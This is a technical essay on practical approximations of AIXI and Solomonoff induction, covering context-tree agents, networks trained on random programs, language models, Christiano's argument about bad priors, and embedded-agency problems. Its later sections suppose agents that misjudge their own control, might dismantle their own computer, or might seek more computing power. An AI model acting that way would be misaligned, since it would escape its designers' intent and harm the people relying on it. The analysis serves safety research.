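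Suppose the agent can now bet on each answer, earning 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, or decline and earn 0.6. (The example ignores the bits that encode the actions and rewards.) An agent with too few simulations may bet by mistake and earn 0.5 on average. With enough simulations it always declines and earns 0.6, which is the best policy under Υ. An agent that had learned the rule would earn 1. Better planning therefore raises the average reward by at most 0.1 in this example, while the missing model lowers it by 0.4.

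A depth of 12 would solve this particular problem, but the rule would still be complex under the prior. With D above 12, the code for a tree that looks back 12 bits along the one relevant path is 25 bits long. For a delay of 1,000 bits, it would be 2,001 bits long, but a program that stores the delay as a number would grow by only about ten bits. If random bits replaced the ten zeros, the tree would need at least 2,048 leaves, one for each combination of those bits and the bit to copy. Each leaf would have to learn the same copying rule separately from its few visits.

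The guarantees that Veness and colleagues prove for Υ apply only when the class contains a good model. Over any number of cycles, the total expected squared error of its predictions is at most

$$\min_{T}\ \left\{\Gamma(T)\ln 2+D(\mu\,\|\,T)\right\}$$

D(μ‖T) measures how far the tree T's predictions diverge from those of the true environment μ over that period. If the next percept's probabilities depend only on the last n cycles, in a way that doesn't change over time, and the trees are deep enough, the bound grows only with the logarithm of time and the error per cycle goes to zero. If the environment also never allows an irreversible mistake, an agent that plans exactly with such a mixture should eventually do almost as well as possible on average, although Veness and colleagues say their argument for this "isn't completely rigorous". In the copying example, every answer adds about 0.69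 to the divergence of even the best tree, so after 1,000 answers the bound is close to 700, which is too large to guarantee anything useful.

The near-optimal scores therefore indicate that suffix trees suit these eight small domains. They aren't evidence that Υ is close to ξ, because an agent can play Kuhn poker perfectly with either model.

Letting D grow without limit doesn't turn Υ into ξ. Veness and colleagues mention a version of CTW with no depth limit, whose worst-case time per symbol grows linearly with the length of the history. That version is still computable, so Putnam's construction yields a computable sequence that M learns but this version never does. MC-AIXI-CTW therefore fails the convergence test as an approximation of AIXI, even though its planner converges.

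### Can a suffix tree represent a person?

If Υ replaced M in the definition of "what she would answer", a computer could evaluate the definition exactly, but the result would have little to do with her. If her record is ordinary text at eight bits per character, a depth of 96 covers the last twelve characters. "Should I keep the box of letters?" and "Should I burn the box of letters?" end with the same twelve characters, so the model gives both questions the same chance of a "yes".

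A greater depth would separate the two questions without making the model much better at new ones. A leaf for a question she has never faced has no data and gives a probability of one half. The mixture combines that with the frequencies for shorter endings, such as how often she has said "yes" after the word "letters". Program P in the letters example simulates her deliberation, including intermediate steps that don't appear in the record. A suffix tree cannot store these steps because it only uses recent bits to look up counts. Q, the rule of thumb, might fit into a tree if it depended on a few words near the end of the question.

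In a game, this kind of failure lowers the reward, so the designer can see it and improve the model. If the prior itself defines the goal, no score reveals the failure. An agent that maximises the probability of "yes" under Υ is optimising for her verbal habits, and would still do so with unlimited simulations.

### Enlarging the class

Veness and colleagues name the restriction to suffix trees as a main limitation and say it would be unrealistic to expect the agent to cope with real images or sound. They treat AIXI as a standard of optimal behaviour that guides practical design, much as the minimax principle does in decision theory. The same planner works with any mixture of models, and the theorem about prediction error holds for any countable model class, so a designer can improve the model without changing the rest of the agent.

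Models are also easy to add, because a weighted average of two mixtures is itself a mixture over both classes. Suppose a designer adds one model that applies the copying rule and otherwise predicts as the trees do, with a starting weight of 1/1024. Each correct answer doubles its odds against the trees. After ten answers the odds are about even, and after twenty they are about 1,000 to 1 in its favour. The agent then bets correctly every time. A bad addition does little harm, since the data soon reduce its weight.

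This is a strong defence of the design as engineering but a weaker claim about AIXI, because somebody has to think of the copying rule first. The ideal mixture already contains that rule and every other computable one, and no designer chose their weights individually. A longer list of models, or a learned predictor such as a neural network in place of the trees, can make the agent more capable without bringing its prior any closer to 2 to the minus program length.

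*A Monte Carlo Algorithm for Universally Optimal Bayesian Sequence Prediction and Planning* (2010) instead samples from a class of models that can express any computation. It weights them by the length of their representation, as AIXI does, and estimates the probabilities statistically rather than working through all programs. But a model must fit into the available memory and run fast enough to keep up with the environment, which the paper describes as an implicit speed prior. A program that could not finish in time would have no influence. More memory and faster hardware would relax both limits, so this design's prior would move closer to AIXI's as resources grow, which does not happen when MC-AIXI-CTW uses deeper suffix trees.

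Later work on CTW agents has mostly expanded the features a tree can branch on. In *A Direct Approximation of AIXI Using Logical State Abstractions*, Yang-Zhao, Wang and Ng (2022) replace the test of a single recent bit at each branch with a test of any yes-or-no property of the whole history that can be written in a formal logic. The property "the bit 12 places back was a 1" would be enough for the copying example. They call their agent the richest direct approximation of AIXI known at the time.

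Yang-Zhao and colleagues tested the agent on controlling an epidemic in a network of 1,133 people based on email contacts. At each step the agent could do nothing, vaccinate a fifth of the people, or quarantine some of them, and it saw only the results of imperfect tests. The researchers supplied 1,489 properties, such as the observed infection rate in part of the network, and a selection procedure kept those that helped predict reward. The agent learned to end epidemics early, while two tree-based methods with the same properties didn't improve.

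In the experiment with the stronger vaccine, the agent also kept vaccinating the same people, even though a person's immunity reaches its maximum after two vaccinations. With the stated costs, each wasted round loses about 113 units of reward. Yang-Zhao and colleagues explain that this limit is hard to learn from data alone, and that the supplied properties didn't contain enough information to identify it. They expect better domain knowledge to fix the mistake. Their convergence guarantee likewise assumes that the supplied properties can model the true environment.

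This is a much wider class than suffix trees, but it doesn't approach the ideal prior. The length of a tree's code depends on its number of branchings, so a property that reads one bit adds as much to the length as one that requires a long statistical calculation. Two designers with different lists of properties would give their agents different priors. A sequence of ever-longer lists might come closer if each property also added the length of its definition to the code, but Yang-Zhao and colleagues don't propose one.

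*A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) keeps context-tree weighting but removes the planner. Its agent, AIQI-CTW, predicts its own return instead of percepts. The return is the total discounted reward over the next few steps, rounded to one of a small number of levels. The agent computes the expected return for each available action and takes the action with the highest, except when it occasionally chooses at random. Each decision takes much less compute because the agent doesn't simulate possible futures.

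In rock-paper-scissors, Kuhn poker and the 4 × 4 grid, AIQI-CTW earned more reward than the older MC-AIXI-CTW within the same limited computing time. In rock-paper-scissors, MC-AIXI-CTW had only 200 simulations per decision, where Veness and colleagues had needed 5,000. Kim and Lee acknowledge that MC-AIXI-CTW can play optimally with orders of magnitude more computation.

They also prove that the general version of their agent eventually comes within any chosen ε of optimal behaviour. The proof assumes that the class of predictors contains the true distribution of returns under the agent's own behaviour. Because that behaviour depends on the predictors, they use an idealised device called a reflective oracle to show that such a class can exist. Trees of limited depth are not guaranteed to meet the condition.

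Predicting returns instead of percepts introduces a separate error when the agent learns from a record of someone else's actions. Kim and Lee construct an environment in which a plan gives a reward of 1 if the agent completes every step and nothing if it stops halfway, while a safe first action gives, say, 0.2. If the earlier decision-maker finished the plan only one time in ten, the agent estimates the value of starting it at 0.1 and takes the safe action. A planner with an accurate model of the environment would predict a reward of 1 for finishing the plan.

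AIQI-CTW has no environment model, so it doesn't widen the class of environment models or bring that class closer to the ideal. MC-AIXI-CTW can at least compute a probability, however poor, that the woman would say "yes". An agent that predicts only returns can't, so her answer can matter to it only if someone turns that answer into a reward.

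## Neural networks trained to approximate universal prediction

A designer can also replace the suffix trees with a neural network and choose its training data so that the best possible predictor of those data is Solomonoff's. *Learning Universal Predictors* (Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues, 2024) tried this by training networks on the output of millions of random programs. Each sequence comes from a different program, so a network has to learn to infer from the start of a sequence what is likely to come next. After training, the network's weights stay fixed, so it adapts to a new sequence only by reading it.

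### Training data from random programs

M is incomputable, but it is easy to sample from, because it is defined as the distribution of what a universal machine prints when coin flips supply its program. A single sample could still take forever, because the program may loop without printing or never stop printing. Grau-Moya and colleagues therefore cap program length, running time and output length. As the number of samples grows, the output frequencies converge to a capped version of M, which converges to M as all three caps grow.

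The experiments used BrainPhoque, a small programming language created for them. Its seven instructions move a pointer along a memory tape, change the number stored there, jump to another part of the program, or append the number to the output. Each program had 200 memory cells and could run for at most 1,000 steps and output at most 256 symbols.

During training, the network's penalty for each symbol is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave that symbol. The expected penalty is lowest when the network's predictions match those of the capped mixture. A large enough network with a perfect optimiser would therefore learn that mixture exactly, though Grau-Moya and colleagues call these assumptions unrealistic. They also stop counting the penalty once a program's output ends, so the target is the version of M that rescales its predictions to make up for missing probability. As in the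 letters example, the probability belonging to programs that don't print in time is then divided in proportion to the predictions of those that do.

### What the networks learned

Grau-Moya and colleagues trained five kinds of network, each in three sizes. Four were recurrent networks, which process one symbol at a time and keep a memory of earlier ones. These included LSTMs, which have a more elaborate memory, and versions with an added stack or tape. The fifth was the Transformer, the design used in today's language models, which has direct access to all the earlier symbols. The largest Transformer had only six layers. They trained each network on 64 million sequences and used separate networks for each of three kinds of data.

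| Data | Standard of comparison | Result on sequences of 256 symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Random suffix trees | context-tree weighting, which is optimal here | the largest Transformer and LSTM match it |
| 15 algorithmic tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings | the true source | the largest Transformer does best |
| Random BrainPhoque programs | an upper bound on the ideal predictor's loss | every network beats the bound, and larger ones do better |

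The suffix-tree result is the most informative because the optimum is known. For BrainPhoque, nobody can compute the ideal predictor's loss, so Grau-Moya and colleagues calculated an upper bound on it. They took the program that generated each sequence, removed redundant instructions and used the prior probability of the shortened program. The networks achieved a lower loss than this bound without seeing the programs, which is impressive, but the ideal predictor's loss may be much lower still.

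Networks trained on BrainPhoque also did somewhat better on the other tasks than untrained guessing. Grau-Moya and colleagues take this as a sign that the networks had learned widely useful patterns, but they don't claim to have shown that any network shares the universality of Solomonoff's predictor. None can share it fully, because a trained network is computable, so Putnam's construction applies to it.

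### What determines the network's prior

Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, describe the result of ideal training with a short formula:

$$Q^{*}=\arg\min_{Q\in\mathcal{Q}_A} D_{KL}(P_w\,\|\,Q)$$

$P_w$ is the distribution of the training data after any selection or reweighting, and $\mathcal{Q}_A$ is the set of distributions that architecture A can represent. $D_{KL}$ is the extra expected loss from predicting with Q instead of $P_w$. More computation can bring a network closer to the minimum of $D_{KL}$ over $\mathcal{Q}_A$, but that minimum changes only if the designer changes the data or the architecture.

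The program sampler determines how much weight each program has in $P_w$. Grau-Moya and colleagues adjusted theirs so that interesting programs came up 137 times as often. They prove that the resulting prior is still universal if the sampler is a computable probability distribution that gives every finite program a positive probability and each individual infinite program zero probability. The prior then equals the ordinary prior for some other universal machine, so choosing a sampler amounts to choosing a machine. But a universal prior can still perform very badly, as Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior shows.

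The step limit removes slow programs entirely. If P and Q from the letters example were BrainPhoque programs with the weights given earlier, Q would barely finish within the limit and P would not. The woman's record would appear about once in 64 million training sequences, followed by "no", which is Q's answer.

A longer limit would put P's answer into the data, but the architecture might still be unable to compute it. Grau-Moya and colleagues note that simulating a program step by step would naively take about one layer per step, although Transformers can find shortcuts for some computations. A six-layer network would have to find such a shortcut for P or memorise its answer. The online essay *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* mentions the more extreme case of a network that never uses the same weights twice. This network needs new parameters for every repetition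 of a loop, whereas a program can include the loop once and run it a billion times. A speed prior would penalise P by only about 30 bits for the same billion steps.

The experiments give direct evidence that architecture affects how well a network predicts sequences longer than those it trained on. The Transformers and LSTMs trained on the same kind of data with the same loss. On suffix trees, the largest of each matched the optimal predictor at the training length of 256 symbols. At 1,024 symbols, the LSTMs still predicted well but the Transformers failed, which a test at the training length would not have revealed.

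The optimiser also affects the result, because many settings of the weights give almost the same training loss and the optimiser determines which of them training reaches. Grau-Moya and colleagues cite evidence that networks favour simple functions even before training, which would help. But they used only Adam, so their experiments can't show how much the choice of optimiser matters.

### A small average loss can hide a wrong answer

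Networks are usually tested on new sequences from the same source as their training data. A low loss on this test means that the network predicts well on average, but rare sequences barely affect the average, and a particular person's record is an extremely rare sequence.

Suppose the step limit were high enough for both P and Q, and a network matched the ideal mixture everywhere except after the woman's record, where it gave "yes" a probability of 1/65 instead of 64/65. Whenever the record came up, this mistake would add about 5.8 bits to the expected loss. But the record has a probability of only about one in a million, so the mistake would raise the expected loss per sequence by less than six millionths of a bit. No ordinary test would detect so small an increase, yet an agent that relied on the network would burn the letters.

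Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, work out the general case. Let η be the network's extra expected loss, in bits, relative to the ideal mixture ξ. They measure error as the squared difference between predicted and true probabilities, added up over all symbols and steps. Averaged over environments drawn from the prior, the network's extra error is at most 0.69η. In one particular environment of prior weight w, the total error is at most about

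$$1.1\left(\log_2\frac{1}{w}+\frac{\eta}{w}\right)$$

With η = 0.01, the average extra error is at most 0.007. But for an environment of weight $2^{-20}$, the bound over an infinite sequence is about 11,500, while the ideal mixture's error in that environment is at most about 14.

The bound can't be improved by more than a constant factor. Li and Teng show this with an environment that always produces the same sequence. They pick a beginning of that sequence to which ξ gives a small probability q, and replace the next N predictions with coin flips. Under ξ, this raises the expected loss by at most qN bits, because the beginning occurs only with probability q. In the chosen environment, the beginning always occurs, so each of the N predictions adds an error of one half. If q is one in a million, replacing 10,000 predictions raises the expected loss under ξ by at most 0.01 bits.

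This is a worst case, and the errors from actual training may not be distributed this way. Networks often do well on rare sequences because they share structure with common ones. But the designer can't infer from the loss alone that a network does so, and doesn't know η relative to M anyway, since M is incomputable.

Li and Teng suggest giving important but rare tasks a larger share of the training data. If such tasks make up a fraction λ of the training mixture, the bound on their average error depends on η/λ, however rare they were before. If records of people's answers make up a tenth of the data, that term is 10η. This limits the network's errors relative to its source, but it wouldn't help with the letters if the source still stopped every program after 1,000 steps.

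Switching to another universal machine is harder. If translating programs between the two machines can add c bits, the corresponding term in Li and Teng's bound grows by a factor of up to $4^c$. For c = 20 this factor can reach about a trillion, so a good average score under one machine guarantees almost nothing about the score under the other.

### Do language models approximate Solomonoff induction?

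Companies train large language models on human text instead of the output of random programs. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (Wan and Mei, 2025) argues that this training still approximates Solomonoff's prior, and that predicting the next token (a word or part of one) approximates his method of prediction.

Wan and Mei's proof turns the language model into a family of programs. Each program contains a compressed version of a text x, the number of steps needed to decompress it and a random seed for continuing it. The model decompresses the text. The better it predicts x, the shorter the compressed text and the greater the program's weight. The weights for all seeds add up to a quantity $\overline{M}(x)$, which can't exceed M(x) because M includes the weight of every program. They conclude that $\overline{M}$ approaches M as the training loss falls.

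That conclusion doesn't follow, because a lower bound can rise without reaching the quantity it bounds. Zenil and colleagues make this objection and point out that a later version of the argument explicitly assumes that $\overline{M}$ is close to M. Even a valid lower bound for every string can give bad predictions. In the letters example, the agent that counted only finished programs had a valid lower bound for each answer, but together the two bounds implied the wrong answer.

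Wan and Mei also build the trained model's weights into the universal machine, so that the programs don't have to include them. For a model with a billion 16-bit weights, this removes 16 billion bits from every program. Sterkenburg's observation that any computable predictor counts as an approximation to M on a suitable machine applies here, because this machine is designed around the trained model. Wan and Mei also found that language models classify texts better when the prompt includes examples on which the model was less confident. This result is useful, but it is compatible with many other theories, so it doesn't settle whether the model approximates M in a meaningful sense either.

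Zenil and colleagues tested 26 language models on digit sequences from a class of 177,591 simple programs. They compared the models with the KT estimator, this time applied to the whole sequence instead of to one leaf of a tree. A mixture that gives this estimator a weight of 0.1 can never fall more than $\log_2 10$, or 3.32 bits, behind it. After 24 symbols, the language models' shortfalls on their worst sequences ranged from 4.5 to 128 bits, with a median of 36.5. In longer runs, the three models closest to the 3.32-bit limit stayed 7 to 13 bits behind the estimator, and others continued to fall further behind.

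The results count against the idea that every language model is close to a universal mixture, but they are weaker evidence than the paper's title suggests. A model that stays 13 bits behind the estimator could still be a mixture that gives the estimator a smaller weight. The test also keeps only the probabilities for three digits, which in one case discards 83 percent of the model's probability. Some other measurements changed a lot when the researchers put spaces between the digits.

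Zenil and colleagues favour a rival method that searches through small programs explicitly. In a separate test, a search that gave shorter programs more weight predicted 65 percent of later bits correctly, against 54 percent for a small Transformer. But giving every compatible program equal weight did better, at 75 percent, so the preference for short programs can't explain the advantage. The Transformer had also trained on only the 16 bits it had to continue, so its score is weak evidence of how a network trained on millions of programs would perform.

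A language model might still predict the woman's answers far better than a practical approximation of M. Grau-Moya and colleagues note that human text suits the tasks people care about, while a universal machine may give those tasks little weight. But a designer who uses the model for this reason has replaced the definition. The agent now aims at what human writing makes likely for someone with her record, and approximating M more closely could make the agent worse at that.

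### Christiano's worry about network priors

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano made a related argument in *Better priors as a safety problem* (2020). *Notes on Learning the Prior* explains his view that fitting a network to data in the usual way implicitly uses the "wrong" prior, and that this is a safety issue. Suppose a network learns from past forecasts and then has to answer questions about the coming years. Many functions fit the past equally well, and the network may end up with the one that has the smallest weights or is easiest for the optimiser to find. Neither criterion has much to do with what a thoughtful person would believe after seeing the same data.

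Christiano argues that a poor prior may handicap some systems more than others, in response to the objection that it makes a system less capable whatever its goals and so doesn't favour dangerous systems over safe ones. A system with a simple goal may only need predictions that experience soon corrects. A system meant to serve people's interests must also answer questions that experience never settles, such as what someone would think of a plan after long reflection. The wrong prior does the most damage on such questions, so systems with simple goals could gain an advantage.

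Christiano's proposed remedy is to let people judge which background assumptions are plausible, and to train a network to predict their judgements on the new questions themselves. This second network arguably has a strange prior too, but people can judge a random sample of the new questions, so the network no longer has to extrapolate from one kind of question to another. Because the sample is finite, the network could still go badly wrong on a small fraction of questions, and Li and Teng's results show how little such errors need to affect the average. The remedy also depends on people being able to judge the questions well.

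If Christiano is right, a designer's ideal is people's considered judgement, and M is only one candidate for expressing it. A network's departure from M is then not always a fault, but it is one when nobody chose it and nobody can say which answers it affects.

### Agents that predict their own behaviour

A learned predictor can also replace AIXI's planning. Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses one mixture over environments and another over policies, which it uses to predict its own future actions. It estimates the value of each available action, assuming it will behave as predicted afterwards, and picks the best. AIXI instead assumes that it will act optimally later.

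This works only if the forecasts become accurate. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) stresses that convergence to AIXI requires the class of policies to include Self-AIXI's own policy. Kim and Lee also report that the original proof of optimality relies on unjustified assumptions. They repair the proof by having the agent sometimes explore at random, which brings its behaviour within a chosen ε of optimal in the long run. Before then, a wrong forecast can make the agent reject a good plan because it expects to abandon the plan halfway.

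Self-AIXI keeps ξ, so its target is still expected reward under the universal mixture. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) describes a version that adds a regularisation term with weight λ to the objective, which can change this target. If λ is positive, the agent may give up some expected reward to improve the added term, which isn't part of AIXI's definition. Setting λ to 0 gives ordinary Self-AIXI.

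### Does a higher intelligence score imply the same aim?

Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, place AI systems on a continuum of machine intelligence whose endpoint is Universal AI, the theoretical ideal that AIXI represents. They estimate that effective compute, which combines better hardware, higher spending and more efficient algorithms, grows about tenfold per year. It does not necessarily follow that systems will come to share AIXI's aim as they approach the endpoint.

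A rising score doesn't support this inference. On Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence, an agent that earned nothing in one environment of weight $2^{-30}$ but matched AIXI in all others would score less than a billionth below AIXI. Every environment in the measure also supplies the reward, so a high score shows that the agent is good at obtaining rewards that somebody else specified. The measure doesn't test what the agent would do if its goal depended on its own prediction of a person's answer. Each universal machine also has its own AIXI, so there is no unique endpoint.

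More compute would help if the designer used it to run the training programs for longer. If all of the tenfold yearly growth went into this, the step limit would rise from a thousand to a billion in six years, and P would finish. Among 64 million training sequences, the woman's record would then appear about 61 times with "yes" and once with "no", and a large enough network could learn to keep the letters. For the first five years, however, the record would have appeared only with "no", and tests on new data from the same source would have confirmed that answer.

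## An approximate AIXI that runs on a physical computer

In AIXI's definition, the agent stands outside its environment. The environment programs receive its actions on a separate tape, and none of them has to model how the actions are produced. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare this to a person playing a video game, who affects the game only by pressing buttons. But any approximation someone builds will run on a computer that is part of the world the agent is trying to predict. *AIXI and Existential Despair* (Christiano, 2011) argues that such an agent is likely to conclude that its decisions have no effect and then behave erratically.

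### Two models of the same wire

Christiano imagines an agent, A, running on a computer inside an indestructible box. An input wire, W1, carries percepts to A, and an output wire, W2, carries A's outputs to the rest of the world. The laws and starting conditions of this universe have a short description, which A can infer. Specifying that A's outputs control the signal on W2 takes about 10,000 more bits, a figure Christiano assumes and considers optimistic.

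He first pretends that A can do perfect Solomonoff induction even though it runs on a computer. Two programs then fit everything A has seen:

- Model 1: A's outputs set the signal on W2, and everything else, including the computer, follows physical law.
- Model 2: Everything follows physical law, including W2, and the program ignores A's outputs.

The two models make the same predictions because the computer sends A's outputs down the wire, and Model 2 simulates the computer and finds the same signal there. Experiments can't distinguish the models, since the simulated computer carries out every experiment that A does. But Model 2 is about 10,000 bits shorter, so it gets about $2^{10000}$ times as much weight.

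The models can still lead to different actions, because AIXI also runs each program on actions that the agent does not take. Suppose that a 1 on W2 switches on a lamp, which earns A a reward of 0.1, and a 0 leaves the lamp off and earns nothing. Christiano adds a deliberately silly Model 3, which works like Model 2 except that A gets a large reward right after it outputs a certain 19-bit string. Let that reward be 1 and the extra rule take 100 bits. Suppose also that A has already output the first 18 bits, the string's last bit is a 0, and the computer is about to send that 0.

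| | Predicted reward if A outputs 1 | Predicted reward if A outputs 0 | Weight relative to Model 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| Model 2 | 0 | 0 | $2^{10000}$ |
| Model 3 | 0 | 1 | $2^{9900}$ |

Models 1 and 2 both predict that A outputs 0 and the lamp stays off. They differ only in their predictions for the output that A won't produce. Model 2 gives both outputs the same value, so it doesn't affect the choice despite its enormous weight. Model 1 gives a higher value to lighting the lamp, but Model 3 gives a higher value to outputting 0 and has far more weight. A outputs 0 and gets nothing, which refutes Model 3, and a similar model with another string takes its place. Christiano doesn't expect A to work through strings in exactly this way, because other models will have more complicated effects, but he argues that a vast number of arbitrary models are shorter than Model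 1 and fit the data equally well.

No program computes exact AIXI's choices, so no program could be a Model 2 for exact AIXI. Pretending that induction is perfect hides this difficulty. The argument makes more sense for a computer that runs an approximation, a case Christiano treats separately.

### How a limited agent might escape

An A that runs on a real computer can't simulate its whole universe, because it is part of that universe. Christiano thinks this limit might keep A from favoring Model 2. Suppose A can observe the signal on W2. A can easily check Model 1 against the signal, since that model takes A's outputs as given. To check Model 2, A has to simulate the computer it runs on, and it has time to do that for only a few of the bits. If A treats every unchecked bit as one that the model might have predicted wrongly, Model 2 loses probability with each of them.

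To put invented numbers on this, let each unchecked bit count as a coin flip, which costs a model one bit. A can check 98 percent of the signal under Model 1 and 1 percent under Model 2. After 50,000 steps, the penalties are:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Extra length | 10,000 bits | 0 |
| Unchecked signal | 1,000 bits | 49,500 bits |
| Total | 11,000 bits | 49,500 bits |

Model 1 takes the lead after about 10,300 steps. Model 3 and similar models also fall behind because they contain the same simulation. A then lights the lamp whenever doing so increases its reward.

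Commenters on the essay suggested that A could never adopt Model 2, because simulating itself would require an endless series of nested simulations. Christiano replied that he can't simulate himself either, but he can learn that physical law produces human behaviour and use that to make predictions.

He expects A's escape to fail as A's abilities improve. A competent reasoner wouldn't treat 49,500 unchecked bits as independent coin flips. If Model 2 has been right whenever A could check it, A should assign some fixed probability to Model 2 being right every time. Even a probability of 1 percent adds a penalty of less than 7 bits, which puts Model 2 ahead again by about 10,000 bits.

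A might also observe its own hardware. Once A sees the voltage that is about to determine the signal on W2, Model 1 has to derive that voltage from physics too, so it predicts the signal correctly only when Model 2 does. To save work, A's inference routine might also represent A's outputs as the result of an algorithm, which would allow A to discover that the two models are equivalent.

In the letters example, the approximation caused the wrong action and more computing corrected it. With A, the approximation causes the sensible action. A lights the lamp because it handles its uncertainty about an unfinished computation badly, and a better method would remove its reason for doing so. An agent that estimates uncomputed facts well was more cautious with the letters but is at greater risk here. A designer who tested A on a small computer would see it behave well and have no warning that the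 upgrade could change this. Christiano concludes more generally that it is fragile to rely on an AI behaving correctly because it has failed to realise something.

Model 1 isn't a safe belief either. An agent that accepts it assumes that W2 will always carry its outputs, whatever happens to the computer. If the computer weren't in an indestructible box, the agent would have no reason to protect it and might take it apart for spare parts. Dividing the agent's belief between the two models doesn't help, because the agent has nothing to gain or lose by any action if Model 2 is true.

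### Objections from AIXI's definition

In a comment on *AIXI and Existential Despair*, Cole Wyeth objects that AIXI, as Hutter defined it, doesn't apply its complexity penalty to actions. Wyeth argues that as long as the agent sees its actuators do what it chose, its own choice explains their behaviour perfectly and more simply than physics could.

Whether this helps depends on what else the program has to contain. Another commenter imagines that A is connected to a repeater, which sends every output straight back as part of the next percept. A very short program can reproduce these outputs by copying the action tape, while a program that ignored the tape would have to compute A's choices by including either A or a universe with A in it. Wyeth's objection succeeds in this case. In Christiano's universe, however, the program already simulates the computer along with everything else. Reading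 the actions from a tape therefore does not shorten the program, and connecting the tape to the right place in the simulation adds the 10,000 bits.

That connection might take fewer bits than Christiano assumed, because a program that has already located W1 may need only a few more to locate W2. He accepted that the number could be substantially lower but thought that enough bits would remain for his argument. The number of bits matters a great deal. Suppose the connection takes 50 bits, and a rule like Model 3's takes 30 bits plus the length of its string. Strings much longer than 20 bits would then have too little weight to compete with Model 1, and A could try all the shorter ones within millions of steps. If the connection took 10,000 bits, A would never finish trying the strings.

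One commenter proposed deleting every model that ignores A's outputs, since such models don't affect the choice. That reason is correct for ordinary AIXI, and Wyeth likewise expects these models to cancel out of the calculation. Christiano answered that slightly longer models, such as Model 3, respond to outputs and would remain.

A further objection is that the strange models might cancel in pairs, because for every program that adds a reward after a certain string, another subtracts the same amount, and the two should be about equally long. But if one program in a pair is even one bit longer, half of the other's weight is left over. For Model 1 to determine the choice between the outputs in the lamp example, the strange models would have to cancel to within roughly one part in $2^{9900}$. Some pairs can't cancel at all, because a reward already at the bottom of the scale can't be reduced.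 Christiano had considered the possibility of complete cancellation and called it "outlandishly unlikely".

The argument therefore holds despite these objections, but only where the simplest adequate model of the world already contains the agent's computer. The approximations that people have run are far from meeting this condition. MC-AIXI-CTW's suffix trees can't simulate a workstation, so that agent has no Model 2 to adopt.

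### When the world can alter the agent's actions

Wyeth (2025) does accept, in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, that ordinary AIXI has trouble when something interferes with its actions. Wyeth's example is a robot that cleans up a nuclear disaster site, where radiation in some rooms flips bits in its computer and makes it misbehave. Ordinary AIXI plans its future actions rather than predicting them, so it would keep going back into those rooms, intending to behave properly this time. An agent that drops an anvil on its own computer makes the same mistake in a more extreme form.

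To deal with this, Wyeth and Hutter devised a variant that Wyeth calls "hardened AIXI". At each step, it uses its percepts to recalculate what it would have chosen at every earlier step, ignoring the actions it actually took. If it sees that its arm moved left when the calculation gives "right", it attributes the difference to the environment. Engineers could teach it about such interference by tampering harmlessly with its computer, and it could then infer that a falling anvil would interfere with its actions permanently. Wyeth proves that, when the interference is computable, the hardened agent receives each sequence of percepts with the same probability as AIXI would in an environment with the interference built in.

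Approximation complicates the repair because a physical agent can't calculate AIXI's exact choices. With more computing power, it may find that some of its past choices were poor, and it couldn't distinguish these from interference. Wyeth suggests that such an agent might conclude that more computing power reduces interference, and so seek more computing power, though he hasn't been able to prove this. The tendency would be an artefact of approximation, because the exact agent never discovers mistakes of its own.

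Wyeth expects the hardened agent to keep believing that it controls its actions, for a reason close to the one that gave Christiano some hope. The agent knows its own choice with certainty, while the physics of its computer is hard to predict. This is always true for exact AIXI, since no program in its model class can compute its choices, but it is true for an approximation only as long as the agent can't predict its own hardware.

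### Predicting actions and percepts together

In his comment on Christiano's essay, Wyeth suggests that the argument fits another kind of agent better. This agent applies Solomonoff induction to its actions and percepts as a single sequence, so its hypotheses have to explain the actions too. Wyeth and Hutter analyse it under the name "joint AIXI". When it considers an action a after a history h, it gives each hypothesis ν a weight proportional to

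$$w_\nu\,\nu(ha)$$

Here $w_\nu$ is the starting weight, and $\nu(ha)$ is the probability that ν gives to the history followed by that action. The agent therefore treats its own action as evidence about the world. If two hypotheses are equally likely so far and give the action probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, considering that action shifts the odds to 9 to 1. In ordinary AIXI, the action alone would not change the odds.

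Under this formula, a physical model like Model 2 no longer gives both outputs the same value. If the model predicts with certainty that the computer will send a 0, it has no weight when the agent evaluates sending a 1. The value of sending a 1 then depends entirely on less likely hypotheses, so the agent's expectations about the action it doesn't take still depend on strange models.

Wyeth and Hutter prove that joint AIXI's predictions can fail even with a repeater. In their version, actions and rewards are single bits, and each reward equals the action just taken. For some sequences of actions, the probability that the joint mixture gives to the next reward being correct does not converge to one, and the probability it gives to the whole run of correct rewards falls to zero. AIXI's ordinary mixture gives that run at least a fixed positive probability, whatever the actions.

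Joint AIXI avoids this failure if it rescales its predictions so that they sum to one. The probability it gives to the correct next percept then approaches one in every deterministic environment, for any infinite sequence of actions. Whether the agent is sure to learn one of the simplest environments therefore depends on how it treats missing probability. Wyeth and Hutter leave open whether the result extends to random environments, but think it unlikely.

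Their negative result assumes that an adversary picks the actions, so joint AIXI might never produce a harmful sequence itself. A physical approximation is further protected because every harmful sequence is incomputable. A deterministic program connected to a repeater produces a computable history, and the ideal joint mixture learns every computable sequence. The theorem therefore poses a problem for the exact agent but has little bearing on a computer that imitates it.

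### Changing the ideal to include the agent

The exact agent has this problem because its choices are harder to compute than any of its hypotheses. Reflective oracles offer a solution. Such an oracle answers questions about the output probabilities of programs that can consult the same oracle, so an agent that uses it can appear in its own hypotheses. Wyeth and Hutter consider this an excellent approach, partly because some reflective oracle is limit computable. A program with access to randomness can therefore approach the agent's behaviour, although the agent still has unlimited computing power.

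Wyeth combines a reflective oracle with joint prediction in an agent he calls self-reflective AIXI. It plans only its next action and predicts the rest of its behaviour. It can therefore learn that radiation will make it misbehave, without the special recalculation that hardened AIXI needs. Like Self-AIXI, though, it may reject a good plan because it doubts that it will carry it out. Wyeth's example is an excellent swimmer that stays on its island because it has never jumped into the water and isn't sure that it would swim. He tried to prove that an agent with enough trust in itself acts almost optimally, but he has since marked the theorem as broken.

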